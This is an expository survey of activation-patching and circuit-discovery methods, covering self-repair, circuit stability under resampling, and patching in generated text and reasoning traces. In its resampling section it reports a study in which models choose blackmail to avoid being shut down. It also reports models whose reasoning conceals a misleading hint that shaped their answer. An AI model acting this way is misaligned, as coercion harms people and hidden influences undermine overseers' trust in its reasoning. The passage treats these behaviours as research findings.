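Holding a component at its original output shows whether its response matters, but not whether the component is a backup or a counterweight, because it removes the response in either case. Both *Conditional Co-Ablation* and Gupta and colleagues rely on this method to show that the responses they found are real.

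If a head directly contributes 1.0 to the logit difference but ablating it lowers the logit difference by only 0.1, later components have compensated for the other 0.9. Comparing each later component's contribution before and after the ablation shows which ones did so. Path patching avoids part of this problem by freezing the other heads, which is how Wang and colleagues could find the name movers despite the backups. Self-repair is also a likely reason why, in the earlier comparison of denoising and noising, restoring head 9.9 had a large effect while corrupting it had a small one.

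If the head's direct contribution is also small, the head may be irrelevant, may work through later heads, or may be a dormant backup. To test for a dormant backup, the experimenter has to remove other components first and has to guess which ones.

Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about the effect of self-repair on circuit searches. Repair is usually partial, and a few components matter far more than the rest, so the important ones tend to stand out anyway. For example, a head that contributes 1.0 still scores 0.3 after 70% repair. But uneven repair can distort the ranking. With 90% repair, the same head would score 0.1 and rank below an unrepaired head that contributes 0.2. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalization, which removes one source of distortion, but backups and counterweights can still respond.

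## Reliability across prompts, samples and settings

Self-repair and most of the effects that patching measures vary greatly from one token to the next, so a component's score is usually an average over a sample of prompt pairs. A selection rule then keeps the components or connections with the best averages, and these form the circuit. Even the small changes in the averages that come from using a new sample of prompts can produce a very different circuit.

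### From scores to circuits

Let $s_i(e)$ be the effect of patching connection $e$ on prompt pair $i$. Researchers want the average effect over every prompt the task could include, but they have only $n$ pairs, so they estimate it with

$$\hat{\mu}(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(e)$$

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of the effect across pairs divided by the absolute value of its mean, so it measures variation relative to the average effect size. If an effect averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its CV is 0.5. The mean over $n$ independent pairs has a relative standard error of $\text{CV}/\sqrt{n}$, which is 5% for a CV of 0.5 and 100 pairs.

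An error of 5% is small, but it matters when many connections have similar scores. Suppose two samples of prompts give these averages for six connections:

| Connection | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Second sample | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.11 |

No score changes by more than 0.04 between the two samples, and the two lists of scores have a correlation of 0.99. But keeping the top three, or everything above 0.5, gives the circuit A, B, C on the first sample and A, D, E on the second.

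The Jaccard index measures such overlap. It divides the number of connections in both circuits by the number in at least one:

$$J(C_1, C_2) = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}$$

The index here is 1/5, or 0.2. It is fairly strict, since two circuits of equal size that share 80% of their connections score only 0.67.

Bootstrap resampling estimates this kind of instability without new data. The researcher draws prompts at random from the existing dataset, with replacement, until the new dataset is as large as the original. Some prompts appear several times, and about 37% do not appear. Repeating the whole analysis on many such datasets shows how much the result depends on the sample.

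### How much circuits change

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, applied these measures to IOI, the year task and subject-verb agreement. They first measured the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small on IOI and the year task. These effects often had a CV of about 0.5 across inputs, while gradient estimates of the same effects often had a CV above 1.

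They then searched for circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, using the integrated-gradients version of attribution patching. They repeated each search on 100 bootstrap datasets, and also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| Change to the data | Average circuit error | Average Jaccard index |
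|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.440 | 0.561 |
| Newly generated datasets | 0.300 | 0.790 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.150 | 0.799 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, which produced the highest errors in the Llama models. On the five model-task pairs that appear in all three rows, the errors are 0.38, 0.16 and 0.15, and the Jaccard indices are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

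Resampling still looks worst, which is odd because an average should vary about as much between bootstrap datasets as between new datasets of the same size. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the error was 0.66 with bootstrap datasets but 0.15 with new ones, so the underlying prompts probably differed in some other way. The table is therefore weak evidence that circuits are more stable under rewording than under resampling.

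The error of 0.440 hardly varied between resampled datasets (a coefficient of variation of 0.123), so it does not indicate instability. On subject-verb agreement, the Llama circuits were consistently poor, disagreeing with the full model on 75–80% of prompts on average. They may have been too small. When Méloux and colleagues varied the method's settings in the instruction-tuned model, the circuits had between 3 and 33 connections. Bootstrap errors in GPT-2 small were lower, at 0.11 on IOI and 0.08 on subject-verb agreement, where every resampled dataset gave the same circuit.

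The settings affected the circuits at least as much as the data did. In the instruction-tuned model, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of gradient method, averaging rule and replacement value, and compared each resulting circuit with the most typical of the seven. The overlap fell as low as 0.086 on the year task and 0.071 on IOI. Yet six of the seven circuits for the year task had an error rate of 0.19 or 0.20, so comparing error rates would not reveal that some circuits had very little in common.

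The disagreement is limited, though. Varying everything at once on the year task in GPT-2 small produced 330 circuits, which together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections. Ninety-four of those connections appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and the most common, from MLP 10 to the logits, appeared in 91.5%.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. They list bootstrap results for eight combinations of model and task, and only the agreement task in GPT-2 small meets this standard.

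### Better estimates and separate templates

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, by Wu and colleagues, attributes part of the instability to the estimator. Integrated gradients give every step between the corrupted and clean inputs the same weight, even if most of the change in an activation happens in one step. Wu and colleagues instead weight each step by how much the activation changes in it. They tested this on four samples of 1,000 prompts each, from a pool of about 10,000, in four models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as with integrated gradients and were about as faithful.

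They ran this test on one template at a time because they found that mixing templates is a separate source of instability. They showed this by finding a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group and hardly at all between groups, so the average over a dataset that mixes the two groups depends on their proportions.

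Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. In one case, they tried to make the model favor plural verbs on one sentence by patching a circuit they had found on another, but the model favored singular verbs instead. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to use few nonzero weights, hoping these would use one circuit for all templates. Overlap between templates rose with sparsity, but overlap between unrelated tasks did too, so the models may just have been reusing the same parts for more purposes.

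### Do different circuits mean different computations?

Low overlap between two circuits may mean only that the search had several equally good connections to choose from. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by varying word frequency, which should not affect how a model does the task. Their models had to copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the same five-word sequence. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from uncommon to very common, and from a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, on three separate samples for each of these five conditions in five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

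The circuits depended only slightly on frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 between two circuits from the same band and 0.366 between two from different bands. Across the five models, this difference ranged from 0.013 to 0.032. Most of the disagreement between circuits was therefore present even within a single frequency band.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested what the differing connections do:

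1. They kept only the connections that appeared in the circuits for all five conditions.
2. They added the connections that appeared in just one condition, such as the band of very common words.
3. They measured how much this raised accuracy on that band and on the others.

The average gain from the added connections on other conditions was 81–97% of the gain on the original one, depending on the model, which suggests that the connections don't do anything special for very common words. An equal number of random connections added only 1–3%. Only 1–2% of the added connections appeared in all three samples. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy.

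A null result like this is informative only if the test could have detected a difference. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorized pair. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the test detected the difference in both structure and function. On the copying task, the test could reliably detect an advantage of about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It could not detect differences between token positions or between features inside one component.

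In Pythia-1.4B, however, circuits for the two bands of less common words reached 92.1% accuracy on the two bands of more common words, while circuits for the more common words reached only 71.7% on the less common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for less common words were larger and contained most of the connections in the other circuits. The asymmetry did not recur in a smaller study of subject-verb agreement.

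They also found that, in the models above 160 million parameters, circuits found with integrated gradients recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. Some of the high errors in the Llama models may therefore come from the search method.

### Transfer between prompt variants

Changing the form of a prompt often alters the computation more than changing the frequency of its words did. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested 32 variants of four tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The variants differed in complexity, syntax or subject matter. For example, an IOI prompt might have three people instead of two, or use the passive voice. For each pair of variants, the researchers checked whether a circuit from the first was as faithful on the second as the second's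 own circuit.

Faithfulness on a finite test set is also an estimate, so they first measured its noise. For each variant, they resampled the 200 test prompts twice, recorded the difference between the two faithfulness scores, and repeated this 2,000 times. The variant's noise floor is the 95th percentile of these differences. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points, and floors ranged from 1.3 points on arithmetic to 21.9 on a task about which object is in which box. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the shortfall exceeded the larger of the two variants' floors.

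Of the 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. In Qwen, a circuit for finding the first of eight objects had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own variant but only 0.27 when the prompt asked about the eighth object.

The noise floor accounts for variation in the test prompts but not in the prompts used to find the circuit. Two circuits found on separate samples of the *same* variant could also differ by more than the floor, so some of the failures may come from an unstable search. An unstable search is less likely to explain a drop as large as the one in Qwen.

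Overlap predicted transfer poorly here too. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither.

A high score on a mixed dataset does not show that the model uses one mechanism throughout. In Llama, a circuit found on arithmetic prompts scored −0.17 on the box task, and a circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on arithmetic. A search on an equal mixture of the two produced a single circuit that scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. Nearly all its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits, though someone who saw only its scores could easily have taken it for a general mechanism.

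### Stability guarantees

Another response to instability is to discard components that the search selects inconsistently. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) deletes each example from a dataset with probability $p$, runs an existing search on the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if the search includes it in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, by a statistically safe margin. The method leaves out components that the search neither consistently includes nor consistently excludes.

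With 99.9% confidence, the same procedure would make the same decision about each certified component on any dataset that differs by at most $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. The defaults for image models are $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, which give 1.17 before rounding, so the guarantee covers a change to a single image. Deleting 99% of the examples in each run would raise $r$ to 59, but the search would then have enough examples to work only if the dataset were large.

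This is much narrower than a guarantee that a fresh sample would give the same circuit, since replacing 100 prompts takes 100 edits. It also doesn't show that the circuit is correct, only that the procedure is consistent, because a search with a systematic bias could choose the same wrong component every time. If two components can replace each other, the search might pick each half the time, and the vote would then exclude both.

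In Anani and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 small, the certified circuit reached 100% accuracy on IOI with 12.9% of the connections, while the ordinary search needed 30%. On the year task, both again reached 100%, with 1% and 4% of the connections respectively. The researchers chose $p$ and $\tau$ separately for each language task and reported the best results, which favors their method somewhat. When they repeated the search in image classifiers using unusual pictures of the same objects, the certified circuits usually changed less than the ordinary ones.

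### Useful controls

Resampling shows whether a result is repeatable, but a repeatable effect can still have an uninteresting cause. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) includes several controls for such causes. The prompts contain three-word patterns in which the third word repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB), and the model must complete a new pattern. Models often fail with one example but nearly always succeed with ten. Earlier work had described a three-stage circuit for this task. Wessel identified the heads for each stage in three models, saved their activations from ten-example prompts and patched them into one-example prompts. The table shows accuracy on 200 ABA prompts.

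| Patch | Gemma 2-2B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen 3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 59.5% | 27.0% |
| Heads from all three stages | 87.5% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| Equal number of random other heads | 9.0% | 66.5% | 30.0% |
| Middle-stage heads, matching words | 70.5% | 83.0% | 82.5% |
| Middle-stage heads, different words | 54.0% | 83.0% | 56.0% |

Patching the random heads shows how much accuracy changes when any heads are patched. In Llama, it raised accuracy by 7 points, about the margin of error for a single accuracy figure on 200 prompts, so a similar gain from chosen heads would be weak evidence that those heads matter. However, one random set gives only one comparison. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their circuits with 100 random sets of connections, and every circuit outperformed all 100. That test is still easy to pass, because random connections rarely form a working path.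 A harder control uses random components that match the chosen ones in depth and in the damage they do when ablated, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* does in its test of backup heads.

The last row uses mismatched donors, which follow the same rule as the prompt but share no words with it. If the patch still works, the activation must carry information about the rule, not just the answer. In Llama, the mismatch made no difference. In Gemma, mismatched donors produced 69% of the gain from matching ones, so these heads seem to carry both the rule and some information about particular words. Wessel ran this control only on the middle stage, so the results for all three stages may include some direct copying of the answer, though patching only the final stage in Gemma gave 67.0%, well short of 87.5%.

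Wessel also had to decide which heads to count as part of the circuit. Gemma 2-2B has 208 heads, so testing each one separately at the 5% level would flag about ten by chance. A permutation test avoids this:

1. For each prompt pair, flip the sign of all the heads' scores with a probability of one half. If the heads have no real effect, positive and negative scores are equally likely, so this should make no difference.
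2. Recalculate each head's average and record the largest.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times, and accept only heads whose real average exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima.

The chance of accepting even one irrelevant head is then about 5%.

Confidence intervals are useful for comparing results as well as for single scores. Wessel ranked Gemma's middle-stage heads with one example and with ten. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity of the two rankings was 0.72 (95% bootstrap interval 0.65 to 0.75), so they were largely but not wholly the same.

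Such an interval covers only prompts like those in the sample. If a dataset has 15 templates, resampling its prompts shows how much the result depends on the names and objects, but not whether it would hold for a sixteenth template. To check that, researchers have to hold out some templates and test the finished circuit on them. Wessel did something similar by repeating the search in Gemma on letter-sequence puzzles. The leading heads in the middle and final stages were the same, but the first stage relied on different heads.

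## Patching long answers and reasoning traces

Most of the experiments so far score a single token, such as "Mary" or "Paris". That design runs into four problems when a model writes a paragraph, or reasons for a thousand tokens before it answers:

- **Positions stop matching.** An experimenter can align two prompts, but not two texts that the model writes itself. The 40th token may be a number in one and a comma in the other.
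- **Each token becomes input.** A patch that changes the third word also changes what the model reads from then on, so a small early difference can grow.
- **Sampling adds noise.** Models usually draw each token at random according to its probability, so the answer can change without any patch.
- **Many wordings are correct.** "The answer is 18" and "She earns $18" are equally good, and no single logit covers both.

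### Scoring a fixed answer

One solution is to score a chosen answer instead of letting the model generate one. The experimenter feeds the answer in token by token and adds up the log probabilities the model gives to those tokens. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) did this in *Inside VLM Chart Reading* with two models that read values off bar charts. They altered the charts by raising or lowering one bar by a single step on the axis, for example from 35 to 30. If a model writes one digit per token, both answers start with "3", so the first token doesn't distinguish them.

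Let $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n$ be the probabilities that the model gives to the $n$ tokens of an answer $a$, each based on the chart, the question and the answer's earlier tokens. The score is

$$S(a) = \log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_n$$

Let $a_o$ be the right answer for the original chart and $a_c$ the right answer for the altered one. Each run has a margin $S(a_o) - S(a_c)$. Niu and colleagues patch original activations into the altered run and compute the normalized effect with this margin in place of the logit difference. Longer answers get lower sums, but every run scores the same two answers, so a constant penalty for length cancels out of the normalized effect.

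In InternVL3.5-8B, patching the image positions around the changed top of the bar gave an average normalized effect of 0.94, compared with 0.49 for the unchanged body. The method suits this task because each chart value has one short correct answer. It doesn't show that the model would have written that answer, since the experimenter supplies the earlier tokens.

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, also feeds in the expected answer but measures the KL divergence between the unpatched and patched predictions at every token and sums them. Comparing the probabilities of all possible answers would be more complete, but it requires averaging over everything the unpatched model might write, which quickly takes too much computation as answers get longer.

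### Comparing a response with a blank

An open-ended response may have no natural counterpart with a different answer. For such cases, Sun proposes clean-to-clean patching, which uses the model's own response:

1. Let the model respond to the prompt.
2. Run the prompt again with enough padding tokens to match the length of the text containing the response, and save the activations.
3. Run the model on its response, replacing one component's activations with those from the padded run.
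4. Measure how much the predictions of the response change.

The positions align by construction, and the baseline is a run in which the model has written nothing. Sun used this setup to study how Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judge statements such as "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown". When the models reasoned step by step, the importance scores of their connections were more consistent across random fifths of the data.

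This could mean that reasoning makes the computation more consistent, but longer responses also provide more tokens to average over, which alone might steady the scores. Because a blank differs from a response in every respect, the method identifies components that produce grammar as well as those that judge the statement.

### Patching the prompt and grading the text

If the experimenter patches only while the model reads the prompt, the generated text doesn't need to be aligned. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) used this approach on instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". The Qwen3 models in the study can answer directly or reason first. On 10–20% of prompts, a model passed in one mode and failed in the other. Reasoning tended to help with "planning" instructions, such as reaching a word count, and to hurt with "precision" instructions,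 such as using only lowercase letters.

Senthil Kumar saved activations from the passing mode while it processed the prompt, then ran the failing mode and replaced one attention or MLP layer's output with the saved activations at the matching prompt positions. The model then generated a complete response with greedy decoding, and the program checked whether the response followed the instruction that the failing mode had originally violated.

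There were 215 such cases across four models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. At least one patch restored 51.9% of the 156 precision cases, but only 30.5% of the 59 planning cases. Senthil Kumar suggests that the benefit for planning depends more on computation during reasoning, which a patch to the prompt cannot recover.

The comparison is uneven, though, because the precision patches went into runs with reasoning and the planning patches into runs without it. A long reasoning trace gives any disturbance more chances to change the outcome. Among the failures that at least one patch fixed, more than three quarters of all patches worked, regardless of layer. The relevant information may be widespread, or these failures may have been so fragile that almost any change fixed them. Patches from unrelated prompts would help to distinguish these explanations.

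Always choosing the most probable token removes sampling noise but gives only one outcome per patch. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) instead sampled 20 continuations for each of five pairs of rhyming prompts. In one pair, the original line ended in "dark" and the patch came from the same line ending in "night". The model then wrote a line ending in "light". The largest effect in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 was 0.48, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.72. The interval is wide because 100 continuations from five pairs are much less informative than 100 separate pairs.

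### Patching during generation

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) patched Qwen2.5-1.5B while it was generating text. To compare correct and hallucinated (fluent but false) completions of the same prompt, Akarlar sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts and kept the 27 prompts that produced at least two of each. For example, the model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" sometimes with "Naypyidaw" and sometimes with "Yangon".

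Both kinds of run start from identical activations and differ only because tokens are chosen at random. Soon after the first generated token, Akarlar replaced one layer's state at the latest position with the state from a run of the other kind, then let the model continue. There were 24 trials per layer, three for each of eight prompts.

Patching a hallucinated state into a correct run produced a hallucination in 87.5% of trials at the best layer and 68.5% on average over all layers. Patching a correct state into a hallucinated run produced a correct answer in only 33.3% at the best layer and 16.0% on average. Akarlar concludes that hallucination is a stable state that is easy to enter and hard to leave. The controls cover only the correcting direction:

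| What happened to the hallucinated run | Correct afterward | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Patch from a correct run of the same prompt | 33.3% | 24 |
| Patch from a correct run of another prompt | 12.5% | 48 |
| Patch from another hallucinated run of the same prompt | 12.5% | 24 |
| No patch, new sample | 10.4% | 48 |

These results suggest that some correct states carry information about the right answer, although the difference from patches from another prompt is not quite significant ($p = 0.056$). The 33.3% figure is also the best result out of 28 layers.

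The evidence for the asymmetry is weaker. With no patch, new samples were correct 10.4% of the time, so up to 89.6% of them may have been hallucinations. To interpret the 87.5%, we would need to know how often a correct run goes wrong after an unrelated patch, or when the model resamples the rest of the run without a patch.

Repeated measurements also vary. Patching layer 20 at the same step corrected 20.8% of runs in one sweep, 29.2% in another and 12.5% in a third. In the third sweep, extending the patch over four steps raised the rate to 33.3%, which Akarlar takes as a sign that correction needs sustained intervention. But that rise is not much larger than the variation between sweeps.

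### From reasoning traces into direct answers

Other experiments start from a reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested whether single states in such a trace contain enough information to solve the problem. They used 1,319 grade-school math problems and two instructions, one to reason step by step and one to give only the final number. Each patch copied the state at one token of the reasoning trace into the same layer of the direct-answer run, at the last prompt position.

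| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy of direct answers | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Problems that at least one patch solved | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Success rate of single patches, by layer | 18–33% | 24–35% |

The third row is much less impressive than it looks. A trace of 100 tokens allows about 1,600 patches in LLaMA, and if each had an independent 0.3% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99% of the time. The success rates of single patches are better evidence, and they exceed the accuracy of direct answers.

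As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 successful patches in LLaMA and replaced each state with a random vector of the same length. Only 20.7% still succeeded, so the content of the state matters, though it is less clear what that content is. The patched model often wrote out new reasoning despite the instruction to give only a number. It was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote full reasoning, but 10.8% of the time when it gave just an answer, close to the 8.7% without a patch.

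Many patches may therefore have switched the model into reasoning mode without passing on much of a solution. This would explain why states from early in the trace worked better than late ones, and states from verbs better than those from the results of calculations. However, when Mehrafarin and colleagues allowed fewer than 25 new tokens, states from the last quarter of the trace solved the most problems, so some late states seem to contain the answer.

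A useful control is to patch from a trace about a different problem, which can transfer a tendency to reason but not the solution. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) patched attention heads this way on 32 word problems and still found some improvement.

### Models that reason in vectors

Some models do their intermediate reasoning in vectors instead of words, so there is no text to read or resample. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied one such method, CODI, in a three-layer transformer that computes six vectors before answering. Its task was to calculate

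$$s_2 = x_1x_2 + 1 \qquad\qquad s_3 = s_2x_3 + 1$$

keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, $s_2$ is 13 and the answer is 16.

They corrupted $x_2$ and restored clean states one position at a time. They recovered every answer by restoring the state at the marker just before the vectors. Restoring the first vector recovered about 80% of answers, and restoring the second recovered about 70% in the earlier layers. Restoring any later vector recovered none, although probes could read $s_2$ from all six vectors.

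The later vectors may still be useful despite this result. Each vector feeds the next, so patching an early one also repairs those after it, while patching a late one leaves earlier corrupted vectors for the model to read. When Liang and Pan instead let the answer position read only one of these vectors, any one of the first four was enough to preserve most of the accuracy.

With four or more steps of calculation, usually only the last one or two intermediate values were readable. Liang and Pan attribute this to the arithmetic. Multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 leaves only five possible results, so the answer no longer depends on much of the earlier calculation. When a prime number replaced 50, no step lost information in this way, and the model's accuracy dropped sharply. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) likewise found that whether several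 such models need their vectors depends on the task.

### Resampling sentences

For written reasoning, an alternative to patching is to change the text and let the model continue. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, argue that studying a single forward pass is too fine-grained for models that read their own output. They measured the importance of a sentence $S$ as follows:

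1. Cut the trace just before $S$ and let the model finish it 100 times.
2. Keep $S$ and let the model finish the trace another 100 times.
3. From the first set, discard runs in which the replacement sentence $T$ means much the same as $S$.
4. Compare the final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\text{answer} \mid T \text{ replaces } S) \,\|\, p(\text{answer} \mid S)\big)$$

They applied this to 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, averaging 144 sentences each. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than calculations. But when they interrupted the model after each sentence and asked for an immediate answer, calculations had the largest effect. A plan may determine which calculations follow, but the model doesn't have the answer until it has done them.

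Bogdan and colleagues also applied attention knockout to whole sentences, blocking all later tokens from attending to a given sentence. The measured effects of sentences on later ones correlated only weakly with those from resampling (0.20 on average). Some disagreement is expected, because resampling includes indirect effects and knockout is meant to exclude them.

A deleted idea can also reappear a few sentences later, so Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, kept resampling until it didn't. They studied four models in a scenario where the model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had a larger effect on that choice.

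Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences inserted into the reasoning trace usually had little effect on the decision, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model had sampled at that point had much larger effects. Handwritten edits can be off-distribution, much like artificial activations, so an edit that doesn't change the decision is weak evidence that the reasoning is irrelevant to it.

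### Does written reasoning cause the answer?

Resampling can show that writing one sentence instead of another changes the answer, but it cannot show that a sentence is unnecessary. If the model writes a step every time, there are no alternatives to compare it with. For example, if the trace is cut before the step 16 − 3 = 13 and every continuation calculates it again, the measured effect is zero even if the answer depends on that step.

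In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) resampled the rest of the response 50 times at each step. With built-in reasoning turned on, 61% of a small Qwen3 model's responses were likely to end correctly from the first step onward, compared with 24% with it off. They describe these problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But every estimate comes from runs that include the remaining reasoning, so the model may instead be reliable at reasoning its way to the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses a better test of when the model has settled on an answer, which is to cut off the reasoning after every sentence and require an answer.

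The same study by Du and colleagues shows that reading a trace is not enough to identify its important steps. Two sentences in one trace suggested checking for an error. One had no effect, while the other raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models asked to pick out the important steps did much worse than measurement noise would explain.

Activation patching can test whether the answer depends on the model's internal states at the reasoning tokens. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) replaces these states with ones from a run without reasoning and compares the drop in the answer's log probability with the drop from patching random other positions. A larger drop at the reasoning tokens suggests that the answer depends on information stored there. It doesn't show that the written reasoning describes that information, since the model could use the same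 positions for other computation. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) sets a stricter test, in which the patch must produce a specific new answer and not just make the original one less likely.

Macar and colleagues moved text between prompts in a similar way. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a statement that a professor favors option B, and selected 40 traces that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first part of the trace, and let the model finish it 100 times. The more of the trace they kept, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, so the written reasoning had carried the hint's influence. The increase was usually gradual, with no jump at any one sentence.

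## What a localization result establishes

In a patching experiment, the researcher sets an activation instead of only observing it. If the researcher changes a head's output, everything before it stays the same, and the model's preference for "Mary" falls, then the change caused the fall. A correlation can't show this, because a head can track the answer without affecting it. Méloux and colleagues note that a component's effect for one input and one corruption is also exact, since anyone can calculate it by running the model. Researchers need to estimate only when they generalize to other inputs.

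A patching result shows that changing this activation in this way changes this output on these inputs. Researchers often want to claim more, for example that certain weights store a fact or that the model follows a certain algorithm. Those claims need further evidence, and some common kinds of evidence for them are weak.

### From "it matters" to "the fact is stored here"

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which MLP layer to edit. Their editing method, ROME, changes one weight matrix in that layer so that the model gives a new answer. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that the layer stored the fact.

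Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this fact by fact. They took 652 facts that the 28-layer model GPT-J completes correctly and edited each one at nine different layers. One edit, for example, made the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. If $p$ is the probability of the new answer, the score for an edit is

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

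so 1 is complete success. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should score higher at layers with larger tracing effects. They did not. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME edits this model by default, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero.

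These figures are weaker evidence against causal tracing than they seem, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Most of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure of edits at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to restore the right answer despite noise on the subject, as in causal tracing itself. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

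Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The model accumulates information over many layers, so an edit to one layer may override what the others contribute. This fits the finding by Hochman and colleagues that most facts have a second path through the layers. Hase and colleagues admit that their explanation is puzzling, because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which suggests that it matters where information enters the residual stream.

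*Does Localization Inform Editing?* argues that causal tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact, which is a separate question from where to change the weights. The paper does not conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing also drew attention to the last subject token, where the editing method ROME works better than at other tokens.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) adapted methods for aligning language models to find the best possible edit at a given location. In one example where the editing evidence for a location looked strong, the best edits at random locations could work as well as aligning the full model. If edits succeed almost anywhere, then where an edit succeeds isn't evidence for or against the trace. Hase and colleagues' result therefore removes a supposed confirmation of the storage claim but doesn't show that the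 claim is false.

### Patching weights instead of activations

A more direct test of a claim about weights is to move the weights. *Weight Patching* does this with a base model and a version of it that has had further training, here in following instructions. Both receive the same input. The researchers copy one component's weights from the trained model into the base model and measure how much of the difference between the models this restores:

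$$\frac{F(\text{base with copied weights}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{trained}) - F(\text{base})}$$

$F$ measures how closely an internal state matches a direction associated with following the instruction.

A small example shows why the two kinds of patch can disagree. Suppose component A multiplies the input by $w_A$, and component B multiplies A's output by $w_B$ to produce the model's output. Training raises $w_A$ from 0 to 1 and leaves $w_B$ at 1. With an input of 2, the base model outputs 0 and the trained model outputs 2.

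| Copied from the trained model | Output of the base model |
|---|---|
| A's activation | 2 |
| B's activation | 2 |
| A's weight | 2 |
| B's weight | 0 |

Copying B's activation restores the output in full, although training never changed B. Only the weight patches show that the change was in A.

In the experiments, the ability probably originated in early layers. Attention heads in the middle layers gathered and routed the signal, and later components turned it into a response. Using the scores to decide how to merge specialized models gave the best average performance of the methods compared.

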